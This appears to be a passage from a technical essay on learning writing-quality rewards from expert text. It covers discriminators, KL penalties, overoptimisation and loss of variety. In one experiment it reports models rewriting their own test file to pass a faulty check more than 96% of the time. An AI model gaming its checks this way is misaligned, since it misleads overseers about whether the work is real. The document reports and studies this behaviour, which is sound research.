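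The comparison puts the strictest filter, the full *DataComp-LM* procedure, at a disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens for training. For larger samples, Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text only with text filtered by a looser set of rules. They estimate that training on the whole archive would start to outperform training on this filtered text at about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Below that, they expect filtering to remain useful.

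If the estimate is right, today's filters are narrow partly to save money, and developers could eventually train models on the poems, plays and home inspectors' websites that a filter would drop. But Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not the quality of the text they generated, so developers would still have to choose a standard of good writing later in training.

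## What a model learns from the contrast

A quality filter learns whatever separates its reference corpus from ordinary web pages. A reward built from expert text works in much the same way, except that training then changes the model's own writing to increase the reward. Premise 3 is that quality is what separates the expert text from the comparison text. It matters more for a reward than for a filter, because training can also teach the model to imitate the expert text's topics, length, period or punctuation.

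### What a perfect discriminator rewards

In adversarial training, a model called the discriminator reads a passage and estimates the probability D that an expert wrote it. The writing model receives D as its reward, so its reward is high when the discriminator mistakes its passages for an expert's.

Suppose a developer trains the discriminator on equal numbers of expert and model passages. Take any feature a passage might have, and let e be the share of expert passages with it and m the share of the model's. For passages with that feature, training looks for the D that maximises

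e × log D + m × log(1 − D).

The first term favours a high D on expert passages, and the second favours a low D on the model's. The slope of the whole expression is e/D − m/(1 − D), which is zero when

D = e / (e + m).

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *Right in the Right Way* and credit it to the 2014 paper that introduced this kind of adversarial training. The result is the expert-written fraction of the passages that have the feature.

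Suppose 30% of expert passages contain a semicolon and 10% of the model's do. In a sample of 100 expert passages and 100 model passages, 40 contain a semicolon and experts wrote 30 of them, so D is 0.75. Experts wrote 70 of the 160 without one, so D is about 0.44. The model gets a higher reward for using semicolons, whether or not they improve the passage.

The same formula applies to craft. Suppose 60% of expert passages and 30% of the model's contain a well-chosen physical detail, and that these details and semicolons occur independently. A passage with a semicolon but no such detail scores 0.63, slightly higher than the 0.61 for a passage with the detail but no semicolon, because the expert and model passages differ more in their use of semicolons than in their use of physical detail.

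A quality that the experts and the model share equally has a D of 0.5 and earns no extra reward. Faults can also earn a reward. For example, if a few expert passages contain misprints from scanning and the model never makes them, D for a misprint is 1.

If the discriminator is always up to date, the model's average reward peaks at 0.5, when its writing matches the experts' on every feature the discriminator can detect. Training therefore teaches the model to imitate the experts, including their faults and habits. If the discriminator is outdated, the model can exaggerate those faults and habits.

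### The same experts, a different lesson

The formula depends on the comparison text as well as the expert text. The table uses invented figures, keeping the experts' semicolons at 30% and changing the comparison text.

| Comparison text | Share with a semicolon | D with a semicolon | D without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own passages | 10% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Web pages | 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
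| Victorian novels | 60% | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The same expert passages can teach a model to use more semicolons, to avoid them, or to use them as often as before, depending on the text the passages are contrasted with. A developer who says only that a model learned from prize-winning fiction leaves out the contrasting text, which also determined what the model learned.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tried to learn a reward for sound reasoning. They warn that labelling every expert solution good and every model solution bad encourages the discriminator to learn style.

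To make style a poor guide for the discriminator, they label a model's solution good if its final answer matches the expert's, so both the good and bad examples include machine-written text. They also damage expert solutions, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus or altering a number, and label the damaged versions bad. These still read like an expert's work, so the discriminator has to judge them by something other than style.

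Fanconi and colleagues tested the steps on school maths problems with a small model. Under the plain split, the reward's correlation with correct answers was only 0.18. It rose to 0.47 when they sorted solutions by their answers, and to 0.54 when they also added the damaged solutions. With both changes, the reward's correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11. A model trained on the plain split solved 31% of the problems, compared with 56% after sorting.

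Most of this improvement came from sorting, which changes the good text as well as the bad text it is compared with. Only the damaged solutions test a change in the bad text alone. They raised the correlation with correctness by a modest 0.07 and hardly changed the trained model's accuracy.

Both steps are also harder to apply to prose. A story has no final answer to compare with the expert's. A developer could damage a good paragraph by inserting clichés, but would first have to know which faults matter, and the expert text was supposed to show that.

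### Four ways to learn from the same poems

Methods also differ in how they use the contrast. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) compared several methods on about 40,000 English-language poems published online by the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 read each poem and wrote a short request that the poem could answer. The models then wrote poems for the same requests, so their poems and the published ones had roughly the same topics.

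Supervised fine-tuning favours each word the poet chose over every alternative, so the model learns line length and old-fashioned vocabulary as readily as imagery. During training, it predicts each word from the poet's preceding words rather than its own, so small mistakes can accumulate when it writes a whole poem.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles introduced in 2024, adds the model's own writing as the losing side. In each round, the current model answers every request. Training then produces a new model that raises the probability of the human answer relative to that of the machine's answer. Each text gets the score

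r = λ × log(new probability / old probability),

where λ is a scaling factor. The scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula with the human text always as the winner. With λ at 1, if the new model doubles the probability of the human text and halves that of its predecessor's, the formula gives the human text an 80% chance of winning. The new model then writes the losing answers for the next round.

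Training can also lower this loss by making the old answers very improbable, without making the human ones any more likely. Cai and colleagues tested a close relative of SPIN for three rounds. GPT-5 scored their smallest model's poems 49 out of 100 after the first round, 10 after the second and 29 after the third. They don't say why the score fell so far, but this weakness in the loss is one possible explanation.

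Likelihood-based rewards use the expert text differently. The model writes out a plan, and the reward is the log of the probability it then assigns to the expert's answer:

reward = log p(expert answer | request, plan).

This reward suits mathematics, where a good plan leads to one answer. A good plan for a poem could lead to thousands of good poems, so it might hardly raise the probability of the one the poet wrote. The reward also never scores the model's own poem.

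In Cai and colleagues' adversarial method, one language model plays both writer and critic. The critic reads an expert poet's poem and the writer's side by side, reasons about them in words, and then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward if it picks correctly, the writer gets one if the critic picks the writer's poem, and each gets a partial reward for a tie.

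The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained models' poems to the published ones. The models have 7 billion parameters, and the test set has 256 poems.

| Method | What the expert poem competes with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning | Every other word the model might have chosen | 5.9% |
| Repeated preference training (similar to SPIN) | The model's poems from the previous round | 5.1% |
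| Likelihood-based reward | Nothing; the model compares its own plans | 3.9% |
| Adversarial reward | The model's latest poems | 25.0% |

The adversarial method clearly did best, and its score rose from 7.8% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 17.2% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The comparison between methods is fair in that the same judge scored them all. But no human readers took part, and the published poems still won three times out of four. Some of the gain may come from planning, since the adversarial model learned to list themes and sensory details before writing, while the fine-tuned one went straight to the poem.

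Fine-tuning can work well, as it did for the ChatGPT models that were each trained on one prize-winning author's work. But those models were much larger, and a model fine-tuned on 40,000 poems by many poets has to average over incompatible styles.

It is hard to find out what the adversarial model learned about poetry. Cai and colleagues report that they could not easily extract a stable list of criteria from the critic, whose preferences may change a lot during training. The rewards of both writer and critic swung up and down on poems. In maths experiments without a store of old answers to show the critic again, the model cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten. Readers can at least inspect RL-XAR's rubrics and object to a particular rule.

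### Controlling what the discriminator sees

Damani and colleagues give the developer more say in which differences count. Their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), scores an output y for a prompt x with

reward = V(y) × D(φ(y), x).

V is 1 if the output passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. The feature map φ reduces the output to the features that the developer wants the model to copy, and the discriminator receives only those features. The reward is V multiplied by the discriminator's score, so if an output fails the check, its reward is zero no matter how human it looks.

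The first experiment with VARL was on repairing faulty Python programs, with 22,000 human-written repairs as the reference. The check was whether the repaired program passed its tests, and φ removed the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%. A model trained on the tests alone was about as accurate but tended to rewrite the whole program, despite an instruction not to. VARL's repairs were about as small as the human-written ones.

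Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the discriminator's reward alone, and that result is more revealing for premise 3. The model learned to make small repairs, but its accuracy didn't improve. The human repairs worked and many of the model's did not, so a perfect discriminator would have rewarded correctness. The actual discriminator apparently learned to judge repairs by their size, which is much easier to see.

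The critic in *Escaping the Verifier* did better on mathematics. Training with it brought the largest model's accuracy to 57.5%, compared with 42.3% for fine-tuning and 66.2% for training with an answer checker. The critic was given the expert's answer and could reason before deciding. When Cai and colleagues removed the reasoning, it labelled every pair a tie. A model can therefore learn substance from the contrast, but only as much as the critic can recognise.

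#### Stories without their sentences

For fiction, Damani and colleagues used 25,000 stories from Reddit's writing forum. They selected stories that readers had voted up, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of expert text. An LLM judge replaced the automatic check, and a generated story passed if the judge chose it over the human story for the same prompt.

When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. The researchers then had a language model describe each story's plot, style, tone and other features, and showed the discriminator only the descriptions. Training became steadier and the judge's reward rose.

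The final model's win rate against human stories was 22%, up from 2%, according to a stronger judge not used in training. Training on the training judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less varied fiction. More than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, which was rare with the other methods.

To measure this narrowing, GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories on 15 features such as genre, pacing and amount of dialogue. Damani and colleagues then calculated two averages over the features:

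- Entropy is 0 if every story has the same value, such as the same tone, and highest if the stories are spread evenly over all the possible values.
- Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the model's shares and the human shares. If half of a model's stories are ominous and a tenth of the human ones are, the distance on tone is at least 0.4.

VARL kept more variety than training on the judge alone and stayed closer to the human stories. It had an advantage on this test because the discriminator was given descriptions of much the same features. The feature map that produced these descriptions prevented the discriminator from using length as a shortcut, but it also removed most of the prose. The discriminator therefore couldn't reward sentence rhythm or much else that a writer might want a model to learn.

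#### When the check is faulty

In the third experiment, the model had to combine several numbers to reach a target. It returned both its solution and the file that tested it, so it could pass by rewriting the test. Models trained on this faulty check alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training with VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and those models cheated about 1% of the time.

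The formula for D helps explain this. About 10% of the example solutions cheated. If the model cheats 90% of the time, D for a cheating solution is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90), or 0.1, and an honest correct solution earns nine times as much. VARL did start to cheat early in training, but the rate soon fell back. Damani and colleagues think the discriminator had learned to treat cheating as a sign that the model wrote the solution. Matching the examples exactly would have left the rate near 10%, though, so the formula is only part of the explanation.

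The examples in this experiment came from another language model, o4-mini, so the results aren't evidence about human expertise. They do show that a contrast can discourage a habit the model overuses. A contrast might also discourage stock phrases in prose, provided the discriminator's input includes them.

### Paired edits

Another way to isolate quality is to have an expert improve the model's own text. LAMP, short for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished", is a collection of 1,282 machine-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction, each paired with a version edited by a trained writer. The paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long and received about eight edits each. Each version has a quality score from 1 to 10.

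An edited paragraph usually keeps the subject, the setting and most of the words of the draft. Anything the editor leaves alone is equally common in the drafts and the edited versions, so its D is 0.5 and it doesn't affect what the model learns. Suppose the editors leave semicolons alone but cut clichés, so that 60% of the drafts contain a cliché and only 15% of the edited versions do. A cliché then has a D of 0.20, the absence of one has a D of 0.68, and a semicolon has a D of 0.5.

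Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on these pairs. The best one learned to pick the better of two paragraphs and to predict a paragraph's score. It judged 74.3% of pairs correctly on average across the five datasets in their benchmark. The table compares it with Pangram, a commercial program that detects machine-written text, and with OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time.

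| Pairs to judge | Trained on edits | Pangram | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text and machine text | 99.8% | 100.0% | 25.8% |
| Long stories | 80.6% | 72.6% | 67.4% |
| LAMP paragraphs kept for testing | 72.6% | 56.5% | 39.8% |
| Two human writers | 67.3% | 47.3% | 68.7% |
| Chatbot answers judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 56.7% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 51.7% |

The average overstates how well the reward model judges writing quality, because a program that only recognises machine text gets a perfect score on the first dataset. Without that dataset, the reward model averages 68% and Pangram 56%. The reward model still beats Pangram by 16 points on the LAMP paragraphs, so it learned more from the edits than how to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text.

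When both texts were written by people, the model trained on edits did no better than o1, which had no such training. This comparison is the closest test of skill in recognising good human prose. The model seems to have learned from the edits how to tell better machine prose from worse.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested the reward model on 100 new machine drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. For each draft, a language model trained on LAMP produced 20 edited versions. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random edited version and the version the reward model scored highest. Three writers ranked each set.

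The reward model identifies large improvements reasonably well but small ones poorly. The writers agreed with it 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. For individual writers, agreement ranged from 55% when the scores were within half a point to 80% when they were more than three points apart. On average, the writers ranked the highest-scoring version 1.58 out of 3, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26.

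### What an edit leaves out

Editing controls for differences that would be very hard to remove any other way, but some remain. Every change puts a few human words into a machine-written paragraph, so a reward model could still learn to prefer text with more human phrasing. If editors also tend to shorten paragraphs, the model could learn to prefer short ones. Each pair also takes an expert's time.

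The larger limitation is that editors work on what the draft contains. They can cut a cliché or a sentence that explains the obvious, but they rarely give the paragraph a different narrator or a better idea. A reward learned from edits can penalise common faults even if its training data includes no exceptional writing, so it might score a flat but faultless paragraph very highly.

Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to compare language models with prize-winning authors, but the reward model had been trained only on edited machine text, and they judged that it couldn't fully reward better human writing. So they expanded its training data with 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, scored 10 each, and 80 paragraphs that creative-writing students had published in literary magazines, scored 7.5 each.

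Those scores were based on the writers' credentials, and no reader assessed the individual paragraphs. The additions also strengthened the link between human origin and high scores that the edits had weakened, because the new high-scoring paragraphs were entirely human-written and the rest of the training data began as machine text.

The retrained model scored excerpts by 50 award-winning authors at a median of 8.9. Language models that wrote from 30-word summaries of the same excerpts had medians between 4.8 and 6.6. Only five of the authors had been in the training data, so the model had learned something that applied to new writers. With detailed summaries of 150 to 200 words, the best language models reached about 7.0, which suggests that much of their shortfall was in content. Students who worked from the same detailed summaries scored 8.6, close to the award-winning authors. The students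 may have written that well, but a reward that partly detects human authorship would produce similar scores.

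## Whether hard training distorts or narrows the target

Even if a reward favours expert prose for the right reasons, premise 4 also requires the reward to keep working while a model trains hard against it. Training can distort the model's writing by pushing a trait well beyond its level in expert prose. It can also narrow the writing by teaching the model to use one successful style for every task.

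### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers often use a KL penalty to limit how far reinforcement learning moves a model. For each text the new model writes, they take the log of its new probability divided by its old probability. The average of these logs is the KL divergence, and training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence.

A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small β gives the reward more influence. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

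new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the old model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. If p* is the distribution in the formula, the training objective equals β log Z minus β times the new model's KL divergence from p*. Training can't change the first term, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when the new model matches p*.

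The formula also implies that if one text earns β more reward than another, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e, or about 2.7.

### Overshooting the experts

In the earlier example, 30% of expert passages and 10% of the model's contained a semicolon. Suppose the developer gives each passage a fixed reward equal to the log of the expert share divided by the model's original share. The reward is then log 3 for a passage with a semicolon and log(7/9) for one without.

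With β at 1, the exponential cancels the log. The formula multiplies the model's 10% by 3 and its 90% by 7/9, so 30% of its new passages contain a semicolon, the same share as in the experts' passages. With β at 0.5, the formula squares both ratios and the share rises to 62%. With β at 0.25, it raises them to the fourth power and the share reaches 96%, because the experts used semicolons more often than the model originally did.

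Retraining the discriminator on the model's current output prevents this. Once the model's share passes 30%, semicolons become a sign of machine writing and the reward for them turns negative. The table compares the fixed reward with one that always uses the model's current share. The penalty still refers to the original model.

| β | Share with a semicolon, fixed reward | Share with a semicolon, updated reward |
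|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 25% |

With the updated reward, the model approaches the experts' 30% as the penalty weakens but never passes it.

The correction has to come often, with little training between updates, to keep the share from swinging back and forth. Suppose the developer trains to the optimum at β = 0.5 before each reward update and measures the penalty from the latest model each time. The share jumps from 10% to 62%, falls back to 10% in the next round, and keeps alternating. At β = 0.25 the swings grow.

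A rubric is also a fixed reward until someone revises it. It can still prevent overshooting if its criteria penalise both too much and too little of a trait, and the judge detects both. In the paper rubrics that Li and colleagues learned first, an off-scope detail loses marks on two criteria that together carry 60% to 70% of the weight, while the criterion that penalises vague paraphrase carries only 10% to 15%. A model trained hard on such a rubric can gain more marks by removing details than it loses by becoming vague.

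RL-XAR's first round of training probably created new faults, because the untrained model scored much higher than the trained one on the second set of paper rubrics. GPT-5.6 also outscored the human authors on that set, 11.5 to 10, so a rubric can separate experts from one model without being a sound general measure of expert writing.

In the fiction experiment, semicolons overshot as well. But dashes rose only from 0.05 to 0.14 per 100 words, far below the novelists' 0.54, and question and exclamation marks became even rarer. Exaggeration therefore explains only part of what changed.

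### When the score rises and quality falls

The standard experiment on overoptimisation is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring real quality throughout training would have required an enormous number of human ratings, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

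The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and is back to zero when d is 7.4.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They fitted a similar curve using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training labels delayed or softened the decline.

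Random error in the reward can't explain the fall by itself. If the error is independent of quality and both follow a bell curve, choosing answers with higher scores still improves quality on average, though by less than the scores improve. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

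A KL penalty didn't solve the problem in their setup. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Training directly on preferred and rejected texts, as *BridgeAlign* does, doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same kind of curve fits methods with no separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length in training did not solve the problem.

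In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. In their theory, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The largest possible gain is roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log M)),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons behind the reward. If K is much larger than log M, the extra freedom can't bring more real improvement, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it. The returns to more data are also small. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

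Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied prompts, including code and mathematics. The best gold score grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, and the pattern was roughly the same when a third of the labels were reversed at random. Noisy credentials may therefore be tolerable in a large corpus. The theory applies less well to RL-XAR, whose first paper rubrics came from only 32 training examples but also drew on what the optimiser had already learned about writing.

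All these studies probably understate the risk, because the gold score is also a proxy. Gao and colleagues note that they could not measure how far their labels differ from what people want. For expert text, that difference includes every case where the credentialed writer's text isn't the better-written one.

### How far repeated rubric learning helps

Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of retraining the reward on fresh data. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score should increase by

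b × d × log k.

With the same constants and d set to 4, one round gives a gold score of 1.2, two rounds give 2.6 and four give 4.0. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. These scores are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that a and b never change and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues expect the calculation to fail beyond some number of rounds.

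Retraining also leaves *a* unchanged, so it doesn't fix errors that every new reward model repeats. If the judge never detects poor sentence rhythm, each new rubric will probably fail to penalize it too.

The second round of training in RL-XAR used both sets of rubrics learned so far, which helped the model correct its new faults without losing its earlier gains. This is encouraging, but two rounds are too few to tell whether the swings would eventually stop.

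### Three kinds of variety

A model can avoid every exaggeration and still write monotonously. "Variety" can mean several things:

- Variety within one prompt is how much a model's answers differ when it receives the same request many times.
- Variety across prompts is how much its manner changes from one request to another.
- Variety across models is how much different models' answers to the same request differ.

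Outputs can vary across models even when each model gives the same response every time it gets a given prompt. For example, ten models asked for a poem about autumn might produce ten different poems, with each model repeating its own poem whenever it is asked again.

Researchers often measure variety within a prompt or across models with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They average the similarity over many pairs of answers. Embeddings are less useful across prompts because the answers are about different subjects. To check whether the style changes from prompt to prompt, researchers can measure how widely features such as tone, sentence length or stock phrases vary.

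Average quality can rise while variety falls. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. That loss of variety might have left a reader of the whole collection worse off.

### How alike model writing is

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested language models on Infinity-Chat, a large collection of open-ended requests like those users ordinarily make. It found that individual models repeated themselves and that different models gave similar answers.

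Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the main results of the Artificial Hivemind paper. One of that paper's leading examples was a request for a metaphor about time, to which the models' answers supposedly fell into just two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues grouped the answers in several ways, including by what each compared time to, and found no such split. They also criticised the baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. They still found some excess similarity, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

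The best baseline for expert text would be many skilled writers' responses to the same request. If 50 novelists continued the same scene and their versions were also fairly similar, a model would need only as much variety as theirs.

The clearest recent evidence that models give similar responses to the same prompt comes from a much simpler task than writing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options with equal probability. More than 94% of calls gave the same option, and in some cases the model assigned its top option over a million times the probability of an alternative. The paper traces the problem to instruction tuning.

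Models can still produce some of the missing variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. One way to do this is Zhang and colleagues' Verbalized Sampling (2025), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. For example, a user asks for several jokes about coffee and a probability for each, then picks one at random using those probabilities. This helps a user who wants more choice, but it doesn't change how the model usually responds.

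### Why rewards narrow writing

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the narrowing to human raters. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicts the raters' choices perfectly will learn the same preference.

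The KL formula shows how training can amplify this preference. Suppose the reward is the text's quality plus α times the log of its old probability. The optimum is then proportional to

old probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β).

Suppose two opening lines are equally good but have old probabilities of 60% and 40%. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.01, the exponent is 6 and the new probabilities are 92% and 8%. The less familiar line becomes much rarer even though it is just as good.

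Expert text could help here, because its label doesn't depend on a rater's taste for the familiar. Canonical and award-listed novels were also harder for GPT-2 to predict than other novels, so a reward that captured this difference would favour less predictable prose. But in RL-XAR a language model still assigns the scores, and its own preference for familiar phrasing could bias them.

Researchers disagree about how well the KL penalty protects variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every option the original model could produce. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes models towards sameness, and that the penalty only opposes that pressure.

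Both claims are right, but the guarantee can mean very little in practice. If two texts differ in reward by 0.1 and β is 0.01, training cuts the lower-scoring text's probability relative to the other's by a factor of about 22,000. A real model may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a small β then favours whichever available model scores highest, however much variety it has lost.

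A stronger penalty can reduce accuracy. In an analysis of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept declining without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserved some variety but reduced accuracy in training. Developers can also reward variety directly, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that keep rare but good answers or reward novelty. VARL's fiction stayed more varied than fiction from a model trained on a judge's verdict alone, which suggests that comparison with a varied human corpus can help preserve variety.

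Imitation is less likely to reduce the variety of a model's output because it doesn't train the model to maximize a score. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's output less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and dataset.

### One pooled standard or many authors

Pooling authors can create a standard that none of them follows. Suppose half the experts use a semicolon in 50% of their passages and the other half use one in 10%, so the pooled rate is 30%. A model that uses one in 30% of its passages, whichever group's style it is writing in, matches the pool but neither group. A discriminator that recognised each group's other habits could detect the mismatch, but one that checked only the overall rate could not.

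The alternative is to set a separate target for each author, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did when they fine-tuned ChatGPT models on complete works. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning. They trained four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one each for Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy, using one novel per author.

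The researchers first built a judge of style from 978 books by 489 authors. It learned to give high similarity scores to passages from different books by the same author and low scores to passages by different authors on the same broad subject. To teach it intermediate scores, they had a language model rewrite some of the sentences in each passage. Similarity to the target author then made up 60% of the reward, story quality 30%, and length and a proper ending 10%.

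| Target author | Trained model | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Mark Twain | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Thomas Hardy | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Charles Dickens | 0.81 | 0.37 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores for Hardy and Dickens to mixed language, such as Hardy's dialect and the French in *A Tale of Two Cities*. These are distinctive parts of the two novels, so the reward seems to have worked best for more uniform styles.

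The same judge supplied both the reward and the final score, and the study had no human readers, so the high scores don't show that the stories read like Austen or Twain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may still respond partly to vocabulary and subject matter.

The Austen score may even reflect exaggeration. A score of 1 corresponds to the 75th percentile of similarity between genuine passages by the same author, so most real pairs score lower. The model's stories average 0.98, which puts them closer to Austen than an author's books usually are to one another. This may be partly because the model had only one novel as its target, while the benchmark pairs came from different books.

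Liu and colleagues also tried different KL penalties on the Twain model and chose β = 0.0005, because stronger penalties tended to produce lower rewards and less stable training. With that penalty, an extra 0.01 of reward would multiply a story's odds by about 485 million at the optimum. A single pass of training doesn't reach the optimum, so the short training probably limited how far the model moved more than the penalty did.

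Separate targets preserve differences between authors but don't guarantee variety within each author's target. The experiment used only 50 plots, and Liu and colleagues warn that using so few can encourage repeated high-scoring structures, such as similar openings. Using a separate model for each author is also impractical for a general writing assistant.

### Whether each passage sets its own target

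RL-XAR seems to offer a way round this problem. In its fiction task, one model continues each novel in the novel's own voice, and each passage has its own rubric. In principle, passages by Wharton and Hamsun set different targets, so the model shouldn't drift towards a single style.

The rubrics for papers cast doubt on this. Li and colleagues originally told the rubric writer to avoid criteria that could apply to any paper. The revisions that favoured human writers replaced paper-specific criteria with a small set that Li and colleagues call "relatively paper-independent". They attribute this partly to a length limit on the instructions, which forced the optimiser to merge criteria. The result is close to one target for all abstracts and another for all introductions.

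A similar style may be acceptable in papers, since readers expect abstracts to follow conventions and few would complain that two related-work sections sound alike. The fiction rubrics may also have kept more of each author's voice, since the task explicitly requires it.

The trained fiction model didn't keep to each author's voice. Its sentences averaged 10 words longer than the novelists', so it wasn't matching the sentence length of each passage. The extra reward for surface features removed most of that excess because it compares each continuation with the author's actual next passage. It also brought semicolons to 0.93 per 100 words, almost exactly the novelists' rate.

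A rubric can be more specific if its writer sees the author's continuation. When Li and colleagues tried this with papers, the human–model gap on the check papers rose from 1.79 to 2.49 with GPT-5.6 as judge and from 1.35 to 2.51 with Muse Spark 1.1. Some of that increase is unfair to the model, because a rubric based on the original section can reward the author's particular choices over equally good alternatives. A rubric based only on the preceding text gives the model more freedom, but it can also end up listing general rules.

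Swapping rubrics between passages would help show which of these happens in fiction. If a continuation of Wharton scored just as well under the rubric written for Hamsun, the rubrics would be setting a common target.

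## Whether the target stays the same over time

A reward can remain reliable under heavy training and still go out of date. Premise 4 also requires that text that once counted as expert still be a good model for writing today. Standards may change after the reference corpus is collected, or a developer may update the corpus and find that language models wrote part of it.

### Scientific prose before chatbots

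Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, measured how hard 709,577 abstracts from 123 journals are to read. The abstracts date from 1881 to 2015. One of the two measures, Flesch Reading Ease, is

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, a score of 100 suits a ten-year-old, and anything under 30 requires a university education. An abstract with 25 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores about 12. Within a typical journal, the score fell by 0.19 points a year. Between 1960 and 2015, the share of abstracts scoring below zero rose from 14% to 22%.

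Science has become more specialised, which could explain some of the longer words. But Plavén-Sigray and colleagues also found steady growth in general scientific jargon, such as "furthermore" and "novel", which new discoveries don't require. Papers with more authors were harder to read, but readability declined over time regardless of the number of authors.

*Evaluation by Citation* found that readability declined in eight of nine groups of articles between 1960–1974 and 1990–2004. *Readability of the 100 Most-Cited Neuroimaging Papers Assessed by Common Readability Formulae* found no effect of publication year, though 100 famous papers are a small and unusual sample. Readability formulas ignore how well a text is organised, so they miss much of what makes an abstract clear.

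With a change of 0.19 points a year, a ten-year-old corpus differs from a current one by about as much as adding two words to every sentence would change it. The change was probably for the worse. A model trained on abstracts from 1965 might write plainer abstracts than referees now expect, and many readers would prefer them.

### A century of poetry

Literary prestige may change even more slowly. In *How quickly do literary standards change?*, Underwood and Sellers (2015) compared 360 volumes of English-language poetry that prominent periodicals reviewed between 1820 and 1919 with 360 volumes, many of them obscure, picked at random from a digital library. The reviewed poets ranged from Wordsworth to T. S. Eliot. Underwood and Sellers expected standards to change so rapidly that they planned a separate statistical model for each 20-year period.

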